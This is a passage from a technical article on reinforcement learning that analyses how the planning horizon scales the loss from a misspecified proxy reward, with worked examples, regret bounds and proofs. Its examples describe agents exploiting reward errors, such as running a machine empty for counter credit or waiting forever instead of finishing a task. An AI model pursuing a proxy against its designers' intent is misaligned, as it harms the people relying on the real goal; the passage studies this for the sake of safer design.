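# How the planning horizon scales the damage done by a misspecified reward

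## Discounting, effective horizons and wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, and in the older theory of sequential decisions behind it, an agent chooses a series of actions to maximize its total reward, a number the designer picks to represent what they want, such as parts made or games won. Designers seldom get this number exactly right. A reward that differs from the intended one is misspecified, and an agent that plans well will then pursue the wrong quantity effectively. The damage depends on the size of the mistake and on how far ahead the agent plans. With a longer horizon, a small loss at each step adds up over more steps, and the agent may also choose a different course of action altogether.

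### A decision problem with two states

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

Suppose a workshop machine is either working or broken, and each step is a day. When the machine is working, the operator can run it fast, which gives a reward of 1 but leaves it broken the next day with probability 0.1, or run it slowly, which gives a reward of 0.8 and never breaks it. When the machine is broken, the operator can only repair it, which gives a reward of −2 and returns it to working order the next day.

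A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It could depend on the whole history or choose actions at random, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that some policy with one fixed action for each state does at least as well as any other, whatever the starting state. In the workshop, that leaves two policies to compare, always fast and always slow.

To compare them we need a single number for a stream of rewards that never ends. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted total,

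V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, today's earnings count in full, tomorrow's count 0.9 and the next day's 0.81. The weights add up to 10, so the slow policy is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The fast policy takes slightly more work because of the breakdowns. Write W for its value from a working machine and B for its value from a broken one:

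W = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9W + 0.1B)

B = −2 + 0.9W

Each line is today's reward plus the discounted value of the machine's state tomorrow. The solution is W ≈ 7.52 and B ≈ 4.77. The slow policy is better by about 0.48, or roughly half a day's earnings.

There is another way to reach 7.52, which is to count visits first and bring in the rewards afterwards. The occupancy of a state and action is the expected number of times that the policy visits them, where a visit on day t counts as γ to the power t. Starting from a working machine, the fast policy has an occupancy of 9.174 on fast running and 0.826 on repairs. These sum to 10, as they must, because every day is either one or the other. Multiply each by its reward and add: 9.174 × 1 + 0.826 × (−2) ≈ 7.52. (The textbook multiplies occupancies by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. On that scale the fast policy spends about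 8% of its discounted time on repairs.)

The second method separates occupancy from reward, which the equations for W and B combine. Occupancy depends on the policy and the transition probabilities, not on the reward. If the reward changes but the policy doesn't, the new value is the sum of the new rewards multiplied by the same occupancies. For example, changing the repair bill by 1 changes the value of the fast policy by 0.826. If the new reward makes the agent switch policies, the calculation is more complicated because the occupancies change too.

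### What 1/(1 − γ) measures

Tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps or on reaching a final state need no discounting. For tasks that go on indefinitely, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to discount. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the total discounted reward stays finite, and the standard methods for computing good policies have strong convergence guarantees. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives two reasons that come from the problem itself. One is the time value of rewards, where (1 − γ)/γ acts as an interest rate (about 1% per step at γ = 0.99). The other is the chance that something outside the agent's control ends the process.

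The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon h, recurs whatever the reason for discounting. It has three interpretations.

The simplest way to interpret the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is as the sum of the discount weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ moves every term one place along and removes the leading 1, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ) = h. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has a value of h, and if no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a higher value.

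The effective horizon h is also an expected lifetime. Suppose that rewards are undiscounted but the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance that it is still running at step t is γ to the power t, so its expected total reward equals the discounted total of the same process without termination. Its average lifetime is the sum of these chances, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals h steps. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) introduces the effective horizon this way, as a time of the order of the expected termination time.

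Real lifetimes can put γ very close to 1. In an example from *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a controller acts once an hour on a process that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hourly steps, so γ^175,200 = 0.7 and γ is about 0.999998. That makes h about 491,000 hours, or 56 years. However, a single γ can represent a lifetime only if the chance of ending is the same whatever the agent does, which would not hold if running fast could wreck the workshop's machine beyond repair.

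The last way to read the horizon h is as a decay time. For γ close to 1, ln γ ≈ −(1 − γ), so after h steps the weight has fallen to about 1/e, or 37%, of its initial value. The weight from step t onwards is γᵗ/(1 − γ) out of a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is a share of γᵗ, so about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the horizon.

That is a lot of weight to leave beyond the horizon, and some authors define the horizon differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* puts it at ln(1/2)/ln γ steps, where half the weight remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) leaves the remaining share as a choice, such as 1%.

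| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon h (steps) | Share of total weight beyond h | Steps until half the weight is left | Steps until at most 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9% | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 36.6% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 693 | 4,603 |

For γ near 1 these are all close to fixed multiples of h (about 0.69 and 4.6), so choosing between them hardly affects scaling. It does affect how one pictures the agent. With γ = 0.99, h is 100 steps, but an event 300 steps away still carries about 5% of the weight of an event today, and it can decide what the agent does now if it is important enough.

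Programmers sometimes turn the soft horizon into a hard one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planners which search a tree of possible futures usually convert γ into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ). *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses "planning horizon" for the same number.

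Some work uses "horizon" for quantities other than 1/(1 − γ). It can mean the length of an episode, which *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets separately from γ. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use "effective horizon" to mean roughly the depth of lookahead search needed to find the best next action when random play stands in for everything beyond that depth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by the AI evaluation group METR, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given reliability.

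### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The designer wants the agent to maximise the true reward R, but the agent optimises a misspecified proxy reward R̂. The states, actions, transition probabilities and, for now, the discount factor γ are the same under both. The agent is also assumed to be a perfect planner, so it finds and follows the policy with the highest value under R̂. These generous assumptions isolate the harm caused by the reward alone.

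The simplest measure of how wrong the proxy is takes the worst single mistake anywhere:

ε = the largest value of |R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| over all states s and actions a.

This is the uniform error. It is a demanding standard, because one bad entry in a table of millions sets ε for the whole table. It is also crude, because some large differences, such as a constant added to every reward, don't change which policy is best.

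In the workshop example, suppose the bookkeeper records the cost of a repair as 1 when it is really 2. Every other entry is correct, so ε = 1. With this error, the fast policy appears to be worth 9.174 − 0.826 ≈ 8.35 and the slow policy is still worth 8, so the agent runs the machine fast. But the fast policy's true value is 7.52, which is less than the slow policy's 8.

That shortfall is the regret. In general,

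regret = (true value of the best policy under R) − (true value of the policy that is best under R̂).

Both terms in the regret use the true reward. If regret were measured by the proxy, it would always be zero, however bad the outcome, because the agent chooses the policy that is best under R̂. The workshop's books show 8.35, which looks like an improvement on slow running but is more than any available policy can earn under the true reward. Jiang and colleagues apply the same principle to an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. They compute the policy in the estimated model, then evaluate it in the true one, taking the largest loss over all starting states.

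The bookkeeper's mistake is fairly benign, because the proxy correctly treats repairs as a cost and gets only the amount wrong. A proxy can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose the operator can also run the machine with no material in it, which makes nothing, breaks nothing and has a true reward of 0. The owner pays by a counter on the drive shaft, which credits a day of empty running with 1. All the other entries are correct, including the repair bill, so the uniform error is again 1. But now the proxy's best policy is to run the machine empty forever, which has a proxy value of 10 and a true value of 0. The regret is 8, which is everything the workshop could have earned.

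Two proxies with the same ε can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether the error makes a bad policy look best. If the counter had credited empty running with 0.1, the agent would have chosen slow running, which has a reward of 0.8, and the regret would have been zero.

ε is easy to underestimate, because a proxy can describe the goal almost correctly and still assign rewards that are badly wrong. In the textbook's example, an agent walks across a grid to a goal square and receives 1 on arrival, so a policy that takes d steps to get there has a value of γ^d. Suppose the designer accidentally marks the adjacent square as the goal. The uniform error is then 1, because the proxy gives 1 where the true reward is 0, and an agent that walks to the wrong square and stays there may collect none of the true reward. A guarantee that assumes an error of at most ε at every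 state and action covers this case only with ε = 1, which is too large to be useful when the total reward available is also 1.

The loss from a wrong reward also depends on the planning horizon. The agent with the wrong repair bill chooses fast running at every γ, so we can track how the regret from the same mistake grows with the horizon. Its regret is 0.48 at γ = 0.9, 7.0 at γ = 0.99 and about 72 at γ = 0.999. Regret grows about tenfold between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, in step with h. It grows nearly fifteenfold between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 because the repair bill always arrives the day after the running that caused it, and the bill counts for less under a heavier discount. For the agent that runs the machine empty, regret at the same three values of γ is 8, 80 and 800.

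All these numbers come from one machine and two particular mistakes. Someone who has to rely on a proxy usually knows less, perhaps only that it is off by at most ε at any step, and not where the errors occur or which policies they favour. Given only this bound, how much true reward can the agent lose, and how does the loss depend on γ?

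## The bound and its proof

If the proxy reward R̂ is within ε of the true reward R at every state and action, an agent that follows the best policy under R̂ has a regret of at most

2ε/(1 − γ).

In terms of the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), the bound is 2εh. It holds from every starting state and for any transition probabilities, and it depends only on the size of the largest reward error. In the workshop, with ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 20. The owner lost 0.48 from the wrong repair bill and 8 from the credit for empty running, both well below the bound.

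### The proof in three steps

The proof rests on one fact about a single policy. Fix a policy π and a starting state, and write V(π, R) for the value of π when R supplies the rewards. Swapping R for R̂ changes the rewards but not the occupancies d(s, a), so

V(π, R) − V(π, R̂) = the sum of [R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)] × d(s, a).

Each bracket lies between −ε and ε, and the occupancies add up to h, so the difference lies between −εh and εh. Scoring any one policy with the wrong reward therefore misstates its value by at most εh.

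Let π* be the best policy under R and π̂ the best policy under R̂. The regret is V(π*, R) − V(π̂, R), and the proof goes from the first value to the second in three steps.

1. Score the best policy by the proxy: V(π*, R) ≤ V(π*, R̂) + εh.
2. Compare the two policies by the proxy: V(π*, R̂) ≤ V(π̂, R̂), because no policy beats π̂ under R̂.
3. Score the agent's policy by the true reward: V(π̂, R̂) ≤ V(π̂, R) + εh.

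Chaining these inequalities gives the bound V(π*, R) ≤ V(π̂, R) + 2εh. One εh comes from undervaluing the policy the agent should have followed, and the other from overvaluing the policy it did follow.

The workshop example shows how far the actual loss can fall below the bound. With the wrong repair bill, slow running has a value of 8 under both rewards, so it is not undervalued. Fast running is overvalued by 0.83 and leads slow running by 0.35 under the misspecified reward, so the owner loses the difference, 0.48. With the faulty counter, the overvaluation is the maximum of 10 and the lead is 2, so the regret is 8. The loss would reach 20 only if the misspecified reward also undervalued the best policy by 10 and gave the two policies equal value.

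The argument holds for any set of policies the agent can choose from, provided that we measure regret against the best policy in that set. For example, the same three steps work if the agent can only use policies that a small neural network can represent.

Here is the bound for ε = 0.01, which would be an error of 1% if true rewards ran from 0 to 1:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon h | Largest error in one policy's value, εh | Largest regret, 2εh |
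|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.2 while the horizon grows from 10 to 1,000, the designer has to cut the error from 0.01 to 0.0001. The total available reward also grows with h, so the loss per step need not get worse. When true rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed h, so the bound is informative only if ε is below one half.

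### A problem that meets the bound

An example with one state and two actions shows that no smaller bound in terms of ε and γ alone can be correct, even though the proof uses two worst cases.

Suppose an agent has two actions and stays in the same state whichever it takes. The good action has a true reward of +ε and the bad action has a true reward of −ε. The proxy reward is 0 for both, so the uniform error is exactly ε. Because the actions tie under the proxy, an agent that optimizes the proxy may take the bad action forever. Its return is then −ε/(1 − γ) instead of the optimal ε/(1 − γ), so the regret is 2ε/(1 − γ).

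An agent that broke the tie the other way would lose nothing, but a small change to the rewards removes the tie. For a small positive τ, suppose the true rewards are ε − τ for the good action and −(ε − τ) for the bad one, and the proxy rewards are −τ and +τ. Both errors are still exactly ε, but the bad action is now strictly better under the proxy, so every agent that is optimal for the proxy takes it. The regret is 2(ε − τ)/(1 − γ), which approaches the bound as τ goes to 0. With ε = 0.01, τ = 0.0001 and a horizon of 1,000, the regret is 19.8 and the bound is 20.

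In this example, the agent makes the same small mistake at every step, and the factor of h is the discounted number of those steps. The example involves no traps, rare states or exploited loopholes.

### Sharper versions

Any extra knowledge about the errors or the agent can be used in one of the three steps, and it usually changes the bound in an obvious way.

Suppose that the reward depends on the state alone, as in a board game that scores positions rather than moves. The agent's policy and the best policy start in the same state, so they collect the same first reward, and any error in it cancels. Errors count only from the next step on, where the discount weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). This is 2ε less than the general bound, which halves the bound at γ = 0.5 (from 4ε to 2ε) but barely changes it at γ = 0.99 (from 200ε to 198ε). At γ = 0 the regret is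 zero, because only the current state's reward counts and the agent cannot affect it.

If the proxy only overestimates, so that R̂ lies between R and R + ε, it can't undervalue the best policy. The regret is then at most ε/(1 − γ), half the general bound. The same bound holds if the proxy only underestimates, because it then can't overvalue the agent's own policy. The halving also follows from subtracting ε/2 from every reward of the overestimating proxy. This lowers the value of every policy equally, so their order doesn't change, but the uniform error falls to ε/2. Both mistakes in the workshop are overestimates, so the owner could have used a bound of 10, which is close to the regret of 8 from empty running.

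Real planners are seldom perfect. If the total proxy value of the agent's policy is within δ of the best possible, the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ. Small losses at each step accumulate, so if every action is within κ of the best one in long-run proxy value, δ can be as large as κ/(1 − γ). *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of lecture notes, derives a term of this form for a policy that is only nearly greedy. A large δ does not always increase the regret, though. An operator who misread the workshop's books and ran the machine slowly would have had zero regret.

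For an episode of exactly H steps without discounting, the occupancies add up to H, and the same proof gives 2Hε. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the three-step comparison to agents that plan with a learned world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. Its bound also covers errors in the predicted transitions, and reduces to 2Hε + δ when the transitions are exact. Unlike a uniform bound, the full version averages the error over the states and actions that each policy visits. It then adds the average for the agent's own policy to the largest average among all other policies, since the best policy isn't known in advance.

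### When the agent loses nothing

The bound limits how much value the agent can lose, and it can also show that the agent loses none. If every wrong action would lose enough value, a small error in the reward can't make the agent choose one.

To state this we need the value of a single action. Let V*(s) be the highest true value available from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the true value of taking action a once in state s and acting optimally ever after. The long-run cost of the action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is zero for an optimal action. Call the smallest cost of any non-optimal action, over all states, the action gap Δ. The claim is that if

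Δ > 2ε/(1 − γ),

then the best policy under the proxy is also a best policy under the true reward.

Suppose the agent's policy picks a wrong action in some state s. Even if it acted perfectly from then on, its regret from s would be at least Δ, and acting imperfectly can only increase it. But Δ is more than 2ε/(1 − γ), and the bound says that regret from any starting state is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This is a contradiction, so the agent never picks a wrong action.

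Equivalently, the proxy is safe as long as ε is below Δ(1 − γ)/2. If Δ stays fixed as the horizon h grows, this tolerance for error shrinks in proportion to 1/h.

The workshop is a useful check because we can also calculate its true tolerance. For the version with only fast and slow running, where the wrong action is to run a working machine fast, the last column below gives the smallest uniform error ε that can make fast running look as good as slow. This is the worst case, in which the rewards for fast running and repairs are too high by ε and the reward for slow running is too low by ε.

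| γ | Long-run cost of one fast day, Δ | Tolerance that the condition guarantees | True tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.0026 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.077 | 0.00039 | 0.035 |
| 0.999 | 0.080 | 0.00004 | 0.036 |

The guarantee gets roughly ten times stricter with each row, while the true tolerance rises slightly. At γ = 0.999 the condition is about 900 times too cautious, because the consequences of a fast day are over within two days. The machine either survives or is repaired and working again, so errors in later rewards hardly affect the comparison.

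When a choice has permanent consequences, however, the tolerance does shrink as the horizon grows. Suppose that an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays put. Choosing room A gives a reward of 1 immediately, choosing room B gives 0, and all later rewards are 0. The wrong choice loses 1 at every γ. Suppose also that the proxy is ε too low at every step for A and ε too high at every step for B. Its total is 1 − εh for A and εh for B, so the agent picks B as soon as 2εh exceeds 1. The true tolerance is (1 − γ)/2, exactly what the condition guarantees. No condition that uses only ε, γ and Δ can therefore be better, but whether a long horizon makes a particular proxy more fragile depends on how long the effects of a choice last.

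### From errors in values to errors in rewards

Older results in this family concern errors in estimated values rather than in the reward. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, studied programs that estimate V*, the best achievable value from each state, and then act greedily on the estimate. A greedy program looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated discounted future value. For large problems, a program can't store a separate value for every state, so it has to approximate, and researchers worried that small approximation errors might produce arbitrarily bad behaviour.

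Singh and Yee showed that if the estimate V̂ is within η of V* at every state, the greedy policy loses at most 2γη/(1 − γ). This bound is tighter by a factor of γ than the one in Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 textbook on dynamic programming.

Their proof looks at the state where the loss is greatest. Call the state z and the loss L. Let a be the best action there and b the one that the greedy agent takes, and write E_a[V] for the expected value of V at the next state after action a. The agent chose b, so b must look at least as good as a:

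R(z, a) + γE_a[V̂] ≤ R(z, b) + γE_b[V̂].

Replacing V̂ by V* changes each side by at most γη. The left side becomes V*(z), which gives

V*(z) ≤ R(z, b) + γE_b[V*] + 2γη.

The agent's actual value at z is R(z, b) + γE_b[V^g], where V^g is the value of the greedy policy. Subtracting this from both sides leaves

L ≤ 2γη + γE_b[V* − V^g] ≤ 2γη + γL,

because no state has a loss greater than L. Solving for L gives 2γη/(1 − γ).

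The agent loses at most 2γη at each step and may lose that much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2γη/(1 − γ). The numerator contains γ because the agent knows the immediate reward exactly and estimates only the value of what follows. If it estimates the action values Q* instead, the error also covers the immediate reward, and the bound becomes 2η/(1 − γ).

The bound is tight in the worst case, although *Upper bounds on policy loss*, which adapts this theorem, describes it as quite likely loose. In a two-state example, the agent in state 1 can stay for a reward of −2γη or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. In state 2 the reward is always 0, so the best value is 0 in both states. If the estimated values are +η for state 1 and −η for state 2, staying looks worth −2γη + γη = −γη, and moving looks worth 0 − γη = −γη. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it stays forever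 and loses exactly 2γη/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198, so to find a policy within 1 of the best, a learner has to estimate values to within about 0.005. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, calculate how many simulator calls are enough for risk-sensitive agents to learn. Finding a good policy takes 4γ²/(1 − γ)² times as many calls in their calculation as estimating values to the same accuracy, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This ratio is the square of 2γ/(1 − γ), because the number of calls grows with the inverse square of the required accuracy. At γ = 0.99 it is about 39,000.

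It is tempting to get the bound for reward errors from the theorem about value errors. An agent that optimises a proxy does, after all, act greedily on values that are slightly wrong. Every policy's value under R̂ is within ε/(1 − γ) of its value under R, so the best values are within ε/(1 − γ) of each other as well. Setting η = ε/(1 − γ) in the bound for action values gives

2η/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ)².

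Singh and Yee also show that an agent with both a value error η and a reward error α loses at most (2γη + 2α)/(1 − γ). Substituting α = ε and η = ε/(1 − γ) gives the same 2ε/(1 − γ)². For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 this is 200, compared with 2 from the direct proof. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, so a bound of 200 is useless.

The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from counting the same errors repeatedly. A value error of ε/(1 − γ) is already the sum of all the reward errors from now on. The theorem about value errors covers estimates with any pattern of errors, so its bound assumes the agent could lose that much again at every step. When values are calculated from a proxy reward, only some patterns of error are possible, because the values must be consistent from one state to the next.

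In the two-state example, a proxy whose optimal values are +η and −η must give state 1 a value of η. It could do so by giving a reward of η(1 − γ) for each step of staying, where the true reward is −2γη, or a reward of (1 + γ)η for moving, where the true reward is 0. Either way the reward error is (1 + γ)η, whereas the shortcut relies on an error of only (1 − γ)η. At γ = 0.99 these are 1.99η and 0.01η, so a proxy with the smaller error could not have produced the damaging value estimate.

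Singh and Yee and the lecture notes both explain another way a squared denominator can arise. Nobody can compute η without knowing V*, but a program can measure how much its estimate changes after one more round of planning. Converting that change into a limit on η introduces a further factor of 1/(1 − γ). The bound for reward errors has a similar practical problem, since ε depends on the true reward. But if the designer has a limit on ε, no conversion is needed and no extra factor is added.

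Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss can be misleading. When a task rewards only reaching a goal, heavy discounting can make the difference in value between reaching it and never reaching it very small. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving at a goal 50 steps away, the best policy is worth about 0.005. For a proxy with ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.2, which doesn't rule out an agent that never arrives. A shorter horizon lowers the bound, but it also lowers the value of reaching the goal.

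### Which way the errors point

The three-step argument for rewards appears in a forum post by Langlois, *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018). Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Langlois asked how strong the effect is when the measure is only slightly wrong, and he isolated three conditions that keep the regret small:

- the proxy undervalues the best policy by at most ε;
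- the best policy beats the agent's policy under the proxy by at most ε;
- the proxy overvalues the agent's policy by at most ε.

Together, the three conditions limit the regret to 3ε. If the agent is optimal under the proxy, the middle condition holds with 0 in place of ε, and the limit is 2ε. The horizon doesn't appear in these limits because Langlois uses the average reward per step. For discounted totals, both limits are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

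The conditions are much weaker than a uniform bound, because each limits the error along only one policy and in only one direction. The proxy must not be far too low where the best policy goes or far too high where the agent goes. It can be far too low in places the best policy avoids. In one example from *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, the true reward is 1 at the point 1 on a line and 0 everywhere else. The proxy gives 0.999 at that point, 0.001 at the neighbouring point 0.999, and −10 at the point 2. Its uniform error is 10, so the uniform bound is useless, yet an agent that optimises the proxy still goes to the point 1, as it should. A proxy that puts the whole reward of 1 on the neighbouring point has a uniform error of only 1 but sends the agent to the wrong place, like the misplaced goal square in the grid.

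Langlois concludes that a designer who lacks better information should err toward underestimating the reward. Overestimates are more dangerous because the agent looks for places with a high proxy reward, and some of these are high only by mistake. But overestimates are also easier to check, since the designer can watch where the agent goes and examine the reward there. The designer may not know where the best policy would go.

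The post offers a way round this second difficulty. The proof doesn't depend on π* being the best policy, though the result's name does. Any reference policy will do, and if it is a human expert's, the bound shows that the agent does not do much worse than the expert. Langlois sketches a training loop that fits a reward that doesn't underestimate what the human demonstrations earned, trains an agent on it, lowers the reward wherever the agent went while still not underestimating the demonstrations, and repeats. He calls the proposal very flawed and means it only to show how one might use the bounds.

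Alex Turner, who wrote the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later criticised the discounted bound in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post that introduces a paper on when optimising a proxy starts to reduce the true reward. He wrote that regret bounds for an agent that optimises an approximate reward are very hard to get, and that the best ones look like 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between the approximate and true rewards, "which is horrible". He also called the assumption that the agent follows the optimal policy extremely dubious.

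The second complaint can be partly answered, because an agent that falls short of the proxy's optimum by δ adds only δ to the bound. The first is fair, but the bound can barely be tightened. Rewards in Turner's formula depend only on the state, so the correct factor is 2γ/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 198 rather than 200. John Wentworth, commenting on the same post, gives the version for a single choice, where an approximation that is always within ε loses at most 2ε, although he objects that real proxies stop being approximately right outside familiar conditions. The one-state problem repeats that single choice at every step and loses the full 2ε each time, so a better guarantee for a long horizon requires knowing more about the problem than ε and γ.

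## When a longer horizon changes what the agent does

The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) grows with the effective horizon h, but whether long horizons amplify errors in the reward depends on what we compare the loss with.

### Loss per step and as a share of value

Multiplying the regret by 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a weighted average over steps, and the bound becomes 2ε for every γ. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines value with the same scaling, dividing the discounted sum of future rewards by the sum of the discount weights. With a reward error of at most 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.02 per step on average, whether its horizon is ten steps or ten thousand.

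We can also compare the regret with the most that any agent could earn. If true rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, no policy is worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ). The regret is at most a fraction 2ε/Rmax of this maximum, a bound that again does not depend on the horizon.

So a uniform error accumulates but doesn't compound. If it compounded, the average loss per step would grow with the horizon. In the workshop, the average loss from the wrong repair bill is about 0.05 a day at γ = 0.9 (6% of what slow running would have earned) and 0.07 a day at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 (9%).

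Totals are the right measure when another cost or benefit in the decision doesn't grow with the horizon. Suppose an audit that would correct the repair bill costs 5. The mistake costs 0.48 at a horizon of 10, so the audit isn't worth buying, but at a horizon of 100 the mistake costs 7.0 and the audit is worth it. Averages are better for comparing tasks of different lengths, or for judging a business whose income grows with the horizon as fast as its losses do.

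Researchers who study how much experience an agent needs face the same choice about how to scale reward. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Wang, Du and colleagues scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the number of episodes an agent needs to find a good policy then grows only logarithmically with the episode's length. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that it must grow at least polynomially.

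That theorem is about learning, not wrong rewards, but its distinction between limiting the reward at each step and limiting the total matters here too. Researchers usually assume that each of the H steps in an episode has a reward of at most 1/H, which forces the total to be spread evenly. Wang and colleagues assume only that the total is at most 1, so a single step can contain all of it. They consider this more natural for tasks with sparse rewards.

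If the whole reward can come from a single step, dividing by the horizon no longer makes sense, because the agent can earn at most 1 however long the episode lasts. Errors of ε per step can still add up to 2εH over H steps. With ε = 0.005, these errors can cancel the entire reward of a 100-step episode.

### A one-off prize against a small stream

Suppose an agent can either finish a task or wait at each step. Finishing earns a true reward of 1 and ends the episode, while waiting earns 0. The proxy also gives 1 for finishing, but it gives 0.02 for each step of waiting, perhaps because the designer wanted to credit the agent for standing by. The proxy's uniform error is therefore 0.02.

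Under the proxy, finishing at once is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0.02h. The agent could also wait k steps and then finish, which is worth

(1 − γᵏ) × 0.02h + γᵏ × 1.

This is a weighted average of the other two values, so it can't exceed both of them. The agent therefore finishes immediately or never, and it never finishes if 0.02h exceeds 1, which means a horizon above 50 (γ above 0.98).

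Since this proxy only overestimates, the one-sided bound εh applies:

| Effective horizon h | γ | Proxy value of waiting | What the agent does | Regret | Bound εh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.4 | Finishes | 0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1 | Either (a tie) | 1 if it waits | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2 | Waits | 1 | 2 |

The regret is zero until the switch, where it jumps to 1, the whole prize, and exactly meets the bound. After that, the regret stays at 1 while the bound keeps rising.

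Averages hide this loss. The regret multiplied by 1 − γ is 0.01 at a horizon of 100 and 0.001 at a horizon of 1,000. As a share of Rmax/(1 − γ), the regret falls from 1% to 0.1%. On both measures the agent seems to do better as its horizon grows, although it never finishes the task. The long-run average reward per step is even less informative. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out that this average ignores anything earned in a finite time. Under the true reward, finishing and waiting both have a long-run average of 0. To see the loss, we have to divide the regret by the value of the best available policy, which is 1 at every horizon. The agent then loses 0% before the switch and 100% after it.

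The general rule is that for a one-off prize P and a per-step error e in favour of waiting,

threshold horizon = P/e.

If the designer makes the error ten times smaller, the switch comes at a horizon ten times longer. An error of 0.0001 still makes the agent give up the whole prize once its horizon passes 10,000, so no error of this kind is small enough to be safe at every horizon. The rule holds only if the agent can collect the credit indefinitely. If the proxy gave 0.02 per step for at most 40 steps of waiting, the credit would total at most 0.8, and the agent would never give up the prize for it.

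If finishing takes ten steps of unrewarded work, the prize is worth γ¹⁰ at the start. The agent now waits when its horizon is longer than about 38. It also waits when its horizon is shorter than about 5, because it then gives hardly any weight to a reward ten steps away. The proxy leads to the right behaviour only between those two horizons. Lowering the agent's planning discount factor can therefore make it finish the task, but lowering it too far makes it wait again.

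### How many switches there can be

Every finite problem has this pattern. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes it as a division of the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain why the pattern holds, following a result that David Blackwell proved in 1962. The value of a policy from a given state solves linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between the values of two policies. That difference is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ, and it can change sign only at those values. A finite problem has finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, so the best policy can change only finitely often as γ rises towards 1.

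Above the last switch, which Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor, a policy that is optimal at one γ stays optimal at every larger one. The true reward and the proxy each have their own last switch. Once the horizon is past both, the regret is the gap in true return between two policies that no longer change. If their long-run average true rewards differ, the regret eventually grows in proportion to h, as in the workshop. If the averages are equal, it levels off, as with the lost prize.

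The last switch can come at a very long horizon. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about where it occurs in two-player games, of which an MDP is the one-player case. In problems with random transitions, the last switch can occur at an effective horizon of the order of 2^(n/3) steps, where n is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million steps.

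In a problem without randomness, if there are n states and all rewards are whole numbers no larger than W, then beyond a horizon of 8Wn³ the best discounted policies also have the best long-run average. To apply this to the waiting example, we multiply every reward by 50, which makes the prize 50 and the credit for waiting 1. There are two states, finished and unfinished, so the formula gives a horizon of 3,200, but the agent switches to waiting at a horizon of 50.

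These are worst cases, and many switches do no harm. But a designer who tests a proxy at horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 and sees good behaviour each time can't conclude that it will stay good at 10,000 without knowing more about the problem.

### Treating a means as an end

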